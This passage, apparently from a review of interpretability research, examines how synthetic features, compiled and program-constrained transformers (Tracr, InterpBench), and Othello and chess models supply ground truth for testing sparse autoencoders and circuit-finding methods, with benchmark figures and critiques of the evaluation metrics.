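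Several patterns from language models reappear in the results. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, the usual set of tests for SAEs on language models, had already shown that reconstruction is not a sufficient measure of quality and that Matryoshka SAEs do well. On the synthetic data, Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, below the 0.97 reached by probes trained with labels. SAEs on language models also do worse than such probes. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision. Two leading designs, BatchTopK, which keeps the most active latents across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, performed about equally, as they do on language models. Researchers knew about these patterns before the synthetic benchmark existed, so the agreement is weaker evidence of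 realism than a successful prediction would be.

The benchmark also led to a new finding about Matching Pursuit SAEs, which had the best reconstruction of all the designs but poor MCC and F1 scores. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in a single step, whereas a Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has picked a set number of latents.

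To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the true directions overlap more. Reconstruction improved for Matching Pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell, and got worse for every other design. When directions overlap heavily, many different combinations add up to nearly the same vector, and a flexible search can find one that fits well without using the true features. A researcher testing on a language model, where the true features are unknown, would have seen the excellent reconstruction but not the drop in MCC and F1.

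*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Anthropic's model Claude, left to work on the benchmark overnight, raised the record F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, it reached 0.97, the level of the labelled probes. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that the SAE designs had been the bottleneck. But in the comments on the post, the author suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and plans to build a varied set of synthetic models.

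### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the right settings from the start, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. For each true feature, they looked for the latent with the most similar direction.

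In the first version, all features were equally common. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

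The second version made some features up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

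Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again came first and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, but they did not test plain TopK. The two teams used different training settings and matching scores, so their numbers aren't comparable. Still, the conflicting rankings show that having a complete list of features is not enough to determine which design is better.

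### Partly random SAEs on real models

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual evaluations can distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. They left the language model intact, unlike Heap and colleagues, who had randomised it, and restricted the SAE in one of three ways. The first version fixed the latents' directions at random values. The second let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and these weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

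| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy with one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test measures how well a single latent predicts a property such as a text's language. Guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The fourth test, automated explanation, is similar to the one Simon and Zou ran on protein latents. On this test, the SAE with near-random directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

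Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. No single restricted version comes close on every test. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But the margins are small given that the baselines are partly random, and some of the tests seem to reward SAEs that do very little. On Llama-3-8B, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5.

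"Near random" also allows more learning than the phrase suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has rotated by about 37°, which can give it a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary feature, but a latent may not need a close match to be useful. The versions with fully fixed parts are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction.

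The same tests showed no special advantage for trained TopK SAEs on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple set-up. That doesn't follow if, as they argue, these tests can't show whether an SAE has found the true features. They present their findings as a criticism of how SAEs are currently evaluated, not as a final judgement against SAEs.

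### Using known features to test the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used synthetic features to check which SAEBench tests are reliable. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench and computed their true quality, then built synthetic versions of the tests and checked whether better SAEs scored higher. The comparison also included a perfect SAE made directly from the true features.

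Probing did reasonably well. With 16 latents per probe, the rank correlation between its scores and the MCC ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 across the kinds of property that the SAE could be expected to cover at least in part. However, the easiest version barely separated the SAEs. Almost all had accuracies above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other tests did much worse. Spurious correlation removal takes a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, switches off the latents most associated with being male, and measures how much of the bias disappears. With ten latents switched off, the usual setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 switched off, scores had a correlation of −0.64 with the MCC, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for recognising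 one class, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of the other classes survives. At the usual setting, its scores had almost no correlation with the MCC (−0.03). With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as SAEs on Gemma-2-2B trained for longer. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

This approach can't check automated explanation or RAVEL. To explain a latent, a language model needs texts that activate the latent, and a feature in a synthetic dictionary has no texts and no meaning. RAVEL needs a real language model whose answers can change. A complete list of features would matter most for these two tests, because they come closest to what people want from interpretability.

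As a partial substitute, Chanin damaged a real SAE on purpose. Shuffling the directions of a Gemma SAE leaves each latent active on the same inputs but gives it the wrong direction. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, as it should. The automated explanation score stayed at 0.790 because that test depends only on when latents are active, so a good explanation score is no evidence that a latent's direction is right.

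### What if real features aren't linear?

All these data are generated by adding up feature directions, but some features of real models may instead lie along curves or surfaces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this, and also that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may do things nobody has thought to simulate. They reply that the benchmark is a lower-bound test. A failure counts against an SAE design because the data suit it perfectly, while a success only justifies testing it on a language model.

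The reply works for linearity, but it also assumes that the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in other respects, which may be false. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that a trained network tends to place features that occur together at right angles, so that they don't interfere. SynthSAEBench spreads its directions apart without regard to which features occur together, so an SAE may face interference that a trained network would have avoided. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's approximation, overlap grows with $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions. That makes it about two and a half times as large in the test that Korznikov and colleagues ran as in SynthSAEBench.

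The settings can also affect the conclusion. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained SAEs.

A failure on synthetic data is therefore most convincing when another method succeeds on the same data. TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features, so crowding doesn't explain why BatchTopK recovered only 3 out of 3,200.

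## The case for compiled transformers

SynthSAEBench can show whether a method finds the right features, but no network produced its data, so it contains no computation to find. Testing a circuit-finding method requires a model that works in several steps and a record of which component does which step. A compiled transformer provides both, because someone writes the algorithm and a compiler then calculates weights that carry it out.

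### From a program to a transformer

Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced the programming language RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. Every variable is a sequence with one value per token. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Some operations change each value separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Two others, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions, as an attention head does. `select` specifies which positions each position reads from, and `aggregate` averages the values there. Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on several tasks and found that the RASP programs for those tasks helped predict how many heads and layers the tasks needed.

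The following program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", counting the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler in *Tracr* first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation, and lists every value each variable could take. It translates each node separately into a feed-forward layer or an attention head, and orders these so that every input is ready when needed. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream (the list of activations at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to) and writes out the weight matrices. Since no two variables share a dimension, every dimension has a label.

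For this program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model has an attention layer, a feed-forward layer, a second attention layer and a second feed-forward layer. The first and last layers do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates the two types. The table shows what the middle two layers do with a start token followed by x, a, c, x.

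| | start | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `is_x`, from the first feed-forward layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Values that the second attention layer averages | – | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, the result | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An attention head gives every position a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so the head can't select some positions and completely ignore the rest. Tracr approximates selection by giving selected positions a score of 100 and the rest 0, so the selected positions share nearly all the weight equally. The start token gets 50, which matters only if the program selects nothing.

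### Scoring a circuit

The input, the four layers and the output make six nodes, and information could flow forward along 15 edges between them. The program uses four of these edges. The first feed-forward layer gets the tokens from the input. The second attention layer gets `is_x` from that feed-forward layer and the positions from the input, and the output gets the result from the second attention layer.

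A circuit-finding method typically ranks edges by importance. Researchers usually measure the ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose there are four true edges and 11 false ones, and a method ranks three true edges first, then two false ones, then the fourth true edge. Of the 4 × 11 = 44 pairs of a true and a false edge, 42 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.95. But if the researcher keeps only the top four edges, one of them is false, and precision and recall are both 0.75.

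The standard methods find their edges in different ways. ACDC works backwards from the output, replaces what each edge carries with activations from another input, and drops the edge if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, and its variant EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points. Subnetwork probing learns which nodes or edges it can remove without changing the model's behaviour.

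Arthur Conmy and colleagues used Tracr models to test ACDC in 2023. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that such early comparisons covered only a few tasks, found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, and relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, which may be wrong. The best known of these is a circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". When Gupta and colleagues tested the model's components one by one, some outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. The first feed-forward layer, which the original researchers hadn't studied, changed the output almost every time.

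### Compiled weights are too tidy

The main objection to Tracr models is that they are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and nothing is in superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they often have more layers than they need and a much wider residual stream than usual. A method could do well on such a model by exploiting its simple structure, for example by reading `is_x` off a single dimension. It could also do badly because it relies on properties that only trained models have. *Tracr* acknowledges this problem and recommends treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

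*Tracr* also tries to make the models more realistic by compressing them. It freezes the compiled weights and trains one matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting program needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to work as well as before. The compressed model dropped the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c, which don't affect the answer, and stored positions in overlapping directions, much as the toy models did.

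Compression changed the mechanism of a model compiled from a program for sorting numbers. The program works out each number's target position and then moves the number there. The compiled model stores the target position by switching on one of several dimensions. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but it seems to have stored the position as the size of a single number. The cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's was only about 0.8. Training had made the model more natural, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked.

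### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues dealt with this problem by making the program part of the training objective. They started with a randomly initialized transformer that had more attention heads than the compiled model. They matched each component of the compiled model to a component of the new transformer, then trained the new transformer by gradient descent so that matched components played the same role.

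Training relies on an intervention that swaps activations between two inputs. Take x, a, c, x as the base input and c, x, x, a as the source. If the compiled model runs on the base but takes its `is_x` values from the source, it averages 0, 1, 1, 0 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new network has to give the same output when its matching feed-forward layer takes its activations from the source. Write $H$ for the compiled model, $N$ for the new network, and $N(b;\,U \leftarrow s)$ for its output on base $b$ when component $U$ has its activations from source $s$. The first loss is

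$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(H(b;\,V \leftarrow s),\; N(b;\,\Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big),$$

where $\Pi(V)$ is the component of $N$ matched to $V$. This loss existed before InterpBench, but it never tests the components of $N$ that have no match, so these can end up doing part of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b;\,U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

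Here $U$ is an unmatched component and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$, so the loss penalises the network if swapping $U$ makes the output wrong. A third loss rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based networks in detail. In these, swapping any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and usually none. Without the strictness loss, some of these components had large effects.

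The known circuits are less certain than these figures suggest. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit at once with average activations, the networks for tasks with discrete answers were still right 63–100% of the time, but none of the counting network's answers were within 0.05 of the right fraction. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many components at once can push any network's activations outside their normal range. Another possible reason is that training had swapped unmatched components only one at a time, so they could still act as backups for each other. For the 69 networks added later, training swapped a random half of them together. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these later networks by replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other inputs. The known circuits still gave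 the full network's answer 97–100% of the time.

### How natural the trained networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared their InterpBench networks with transformers they had trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the counting program, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's weight distribution and that of the ordinary transformer. It was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the Tracr model, where 0 means the distributions are identical. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracies correlated with those of the ordinary transformers at 0.80 for InterpBench networks and 0.57 for Tracr models.

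Both comparisons use tiny transformers that each do one task, so they provide little evidence about language models. The networks also have very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every swap test. Such small gradients may be unnatural, and they could put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage.

ACDC came first in the 2024 ranking, and EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Edge-based subnetwork probing was a close third, followed by node-based subnetwork probing, and plain EAP came last. Earlier tests had not detected the difference between ACDC and node-based subnetwork probing, but the 2024 tests did (p ≈ 0.0004).

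### Newer results

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran these methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. They had to leave out 48 InterpBench networks whose circuits duplicated those of eight others, so the benchmark's 86 networks provide far fewer than 86 distinct tests. In the table, precision and recall are for circuits with no more edges than the true one. The last column measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full network's across a range of circuit sizes, where 0 is best. That column is a mean, and the others are medians.

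| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Distance from the network's behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

Even the best methods, with an AUROC of 0.98, miss about 40% of the true edges when they have to return a circuit of the right size. The true circuit typically contains only 5.7% of the edges, so a few highly ranked false edges greatly reduce precision but hardly affect the AUROC.

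The last column shows why it helps to know the circuit. Judged by behaviour alone, subnetwork probing on edges is nearly as good as ACDC and better than EAP-IG. But it recovers fewer true edges than either, because a set of edges can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the set the network uses.

Known circuits also help check methods that never intervene on the model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts later activations from earlier ones with a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and treats the remaining coefficients as edges. These correlations need not reflect causes, but on 16 InterpBench networks the method was about as accurate as EAP-IG and used much less computation.

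On ordinary language models, researchers have to rely on faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when they replace everything outside it. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), measured faithfulness on four language models and added a test against the known circuit of one InterpBench-style network. The two tests disagreed sharply about exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each edge rather than estimating it. It produced the most faithful circuits on GPT-2, but on the known circuit its AUROC was 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores, while a version of EAP-IG reached 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run the slow exact method on too few examples, or that testing edges one at a time misses their joint effects. With only one known circuit, the result could also be due to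 chance.

Geng and colleagues tested the faithfulness metric. They made variants of known circuits by exchanging some components for others, keeping the size the same, and checked how often each variant gave the full network's answer on new inputs. One of their networks swaps neighbouring elements in a list. For this network, when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit that matched the network's answers less often had the higher faithfulness in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and a variant. That circuit matched the answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When they used signals from other inputs instead of zeros, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness in only 1% of comparisons.

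Such errors were more common in pretrained language models. Even with signals from other inputs, the worse of two circuits found by discovery methods had the higher faithfulness in 18.0% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for InterpBench. The tasks also differed, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a scoring rule that works on InterpBench will work as well on a language model.

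### No such answer for biological models

Nobody can score a circuit found in a protein or gene-expression model this way. Swiss-Prot records where a protein's binding site is, but no database lists the attention heads that ESM-2 uses to recognise one. Similarly, TRRUST lists connections between genes in a cell, not between components of Geneformer.

Simon and Zou's collagen experiment, for example, linked three latents to the rule that glycine comes at every third position, but it did not trace the components that carry this information along the chain. A short RASP program could apply the same rule, and its compiled circuit would be fully known. ESM-2 might still use a different circuit to follow the rule. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for any real-world transformer.

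## The case for board-game models

Gupta and colleagues know the circuits in their networks because they constrained training to follow a program. A board-game model learns without that constraint, by predicting the next move in a game much as a language model predicts the next token. Nobody knows its circuits in advance, but a short program can compute the true state of the board after every move. Karvonen and colleagues place such models between synthetic data and models of natural language.

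### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

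Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and nothing in the input showed which squares are neighbours. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. That model's error rate was 0.02%.

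Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can learn nonlinear relationships, were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% for the random network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

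To test whether the model uses this representation, they picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe output a different colour for it. If the model relies on the representation, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. They compared the $N$ legal moves on that board with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted false positives and false negatives. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across another 1,000 that no legal game could produce.

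### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the representation was linear after all. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. At the best layer, linear probes were 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with 75.0% with black and white labels.

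A little algebra shows why linear probes failed on the original labels. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black if $mt = 1$ and white if $mt = -1$. If the activations contain $m$ and $t$ but not their product, a linear probe can only compute

$$am + bt + k.$$

A disc is black in two cases, $m=t=1$ and $m=t=-1$, and the linear probe's outputs for these add up to $2k$. Its outputs for the two white cases also add up to $2k$. The probe's output therefore can't be positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$, so it can tell the two colors apart.

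The simpler representation also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

The first set of labels described the board correctly but did not match how the model represented it, which matters when testing interpretability methods. Suppose an SAE has a latent that is active exactly when the disc on D3 is "mine". If scored against "black disc on D3", it would be right about half the time and find about half the cases, for an F1 of about 0.5. If scored against "my disc on D3", its F1 would be 1. A researcher who had only the first score would blame the SAE. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions".

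Wrong labels can also make a poor result look respectable. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on simple facts about the moves, such as who had played on each square and how long ago, without computing which discs had flipped. These baseline classifiers were about 80% accurate. Garg's linear probe for black and white reached only 74.5%, so it gave no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 98.6%, which is 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

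The new labels may need revising too. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found that the separate directions for each square and colour can be built from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that a probe with this structure was 99.2% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary linear probe, and needed only 58% as many parameters. A method that reported 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of square and state, would score perfectly against the current labels but miss this structure.

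### Scoring SAEs on chess and Othello

Karvonen and colleagues built a test for SAEs from Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture, which had trained on 16 million human games. They defined a board property as any function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1, and they included one for every combination of piece and square. For chess they added 14 strategic concepts, such as pins and forks, based on their own knowledge and earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. They added none for Othello, because Othello-GPT had learned from random moves.

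Their coverage score measures whether single latents match single properties. A latent counts as active when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, the score takes the latent with the highest F1, and then averages over properties:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ at cut-off } t;\; g)$$

Karvonen and colleagues tried ten values of $t$ and reported the best result.

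Board reconstruction measures how well the state of the board can be recovered from all the latents together. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to identify the board properties that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 new games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any latent that detects it was active, and computed the F1 score of the resulting board.

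Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ widely. Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and four latents each detect a different arrangement of pieces that includes this knight. Each latent is active on a different 25 of these positions and is never active when the knight is absent. Each has an F1 of only 0.40 for the knight, so coverage is low, but every one of the 100 positions activates one of the latents, so reconstruction is perfect.

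The table shows the best scores for pieces on squares.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly found something that the models had learned, but they did not recover everything that the probes could. (A breakdown by property in the same paper gives lower SAE scores for chess pieces, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.)

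A scoring error may explain part of the gap in Othello coverage between the SAE and the linear probe. Cao and colleagues noticed that the published code scores 128 properties but divides by 192, because it also counts "empty" for every square, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 in the table came from this code, the average F1 over the scored properties was 0.78, and the error accounts for more than half of the gap.

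The choice of properties matters too. This table compares several chess properties.

| Property | Linear probe F1, trained model | SAE coverage, trained model | SAE coverage, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Fork available | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
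| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Testing whether a player still has a queen is nearly useless, because the random network scores 0.93. Players usually have their queens early in the game, so the move number largely predicts the answer. The perfect score for check is also less impressive than it looks, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. En passant, a special pawn capture that is legal for only one move, is a much better test.

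Karvonen and colleagues dealt with one such shortcut by not scoring pieces on their starting squares. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01 with those squares excluded and 0.52 with them included.

For forks and pins, even the linear probes did poorly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent these concepts linearly, and they don't know whether it represents them at all. So even with exact labels, a poor result could be because of a limitation in either the model or the method, as with Geneformer's poor results on gene regulation. Stronger chess models may be better subjects. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features in the chess model MAIA-3 that activate on the squares involved in forks and pins, but it identified them from the positions that activate them most, without scoring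 them against labels.

The new scores showed a difference that older measures had missed. SAEs with 8,192 latents had higher coverage and reconstruction than SAEs with 4,096, although they were no better at balancing sparsity against preserving the model's predictions. The scores have been less useful for choosing between SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared five designs on the chess model and found no clear differences in their best scores.

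### One algorithm or many local rules?

Researchers can know the state of the board without knowing how the model computes it. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to use the obvious algorithm, which updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and games last up to 60 moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model combines many rules about small parts of the board. One rule is, roughly, that if someone has played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. To predict legal moves, the model seems to rely on neurons that each detect a few arrangements of discs. Neurons in three layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 arrangements that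 can make a move legal, with an F1 above 0.99.

Lin and colleagues can't rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm. A commenter on their post objected that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran on parallel hardware. The rules might still amount to one algorithm if a short description could generate them all.

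Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. For each square, Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons identified from the trees as detecting one arrangement that makes a move there legal. On the 48 squares away from the centre, this reduced the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that arrangement made the move legal, and in only 0.76% of cases where a different arrangement did.

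Singh and colleagues offer their list of rules and neurons as a reference for testing other methods. Unlike the state of the board, this list describes the model's mechanism, but it comes from an interpretability method, so it isn't independent ground truth. It is also incomplete. After they switched off the neurons, the move usually remained fairly probable, which suggests that the model has other ways of predicting it. They also note that their trees leave out a mechanism that carries changes of ownership forward from earlier moves, which Maar (2025) found in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*.

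The model may not always use the full board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. Yet changing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model may use both the board and some shortcuts.

The training data also affects whether a model tracks the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, checked whether two openings that lead to the same position also lead to the same predicted moves. A model trained on random games passed, but one trained on championship games failed for most pairs. Scoring an interpretability method on the championship model against the true board would penalise the method for the model's mistakes. *Verification of the Implicit World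 Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a stricter check for chess models, in which an adversary chooses legal moves to try to make the model break the rules.

### Other architectures and newer tests

The original finding also holds in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board linearly even from a one-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all seven learned the board's layout.

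Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used variants of Othello in *MetaOthello*. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip, so the same moves can produce a different board. They trained models on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant, and found that directions from one game's probe could steer the model's predictions for the other game nearly as well as directions from the correct probe. In another experiment, the second game was standard Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of 0.03, which rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation. Rotation also raised the similarity of randomised probes to 0.68, so 0.68 is the baseline for judging that result.

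To test whether methods can detect a broken rule, Cao and colleagues replaced single moves in legal games with illegal ones and measured how much the activations changed from one move to the next, compared with legal games. This detector needs no examples of illegal moves. Its AUROC was 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight SAE designs. A linear probe trained on labelled illegal moves reached 0.94 on its own test games, so the activations contained much of the information that a better unsupervised method would need.

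Other researchers now routinely use the labels. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how the chess model Maia-2 imitates players of different strengths, used 93 labelled chess concepts to decide which version of each SAE to keep. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) used the coverage score to test a new architecture.

### Computed labels and protein annotations

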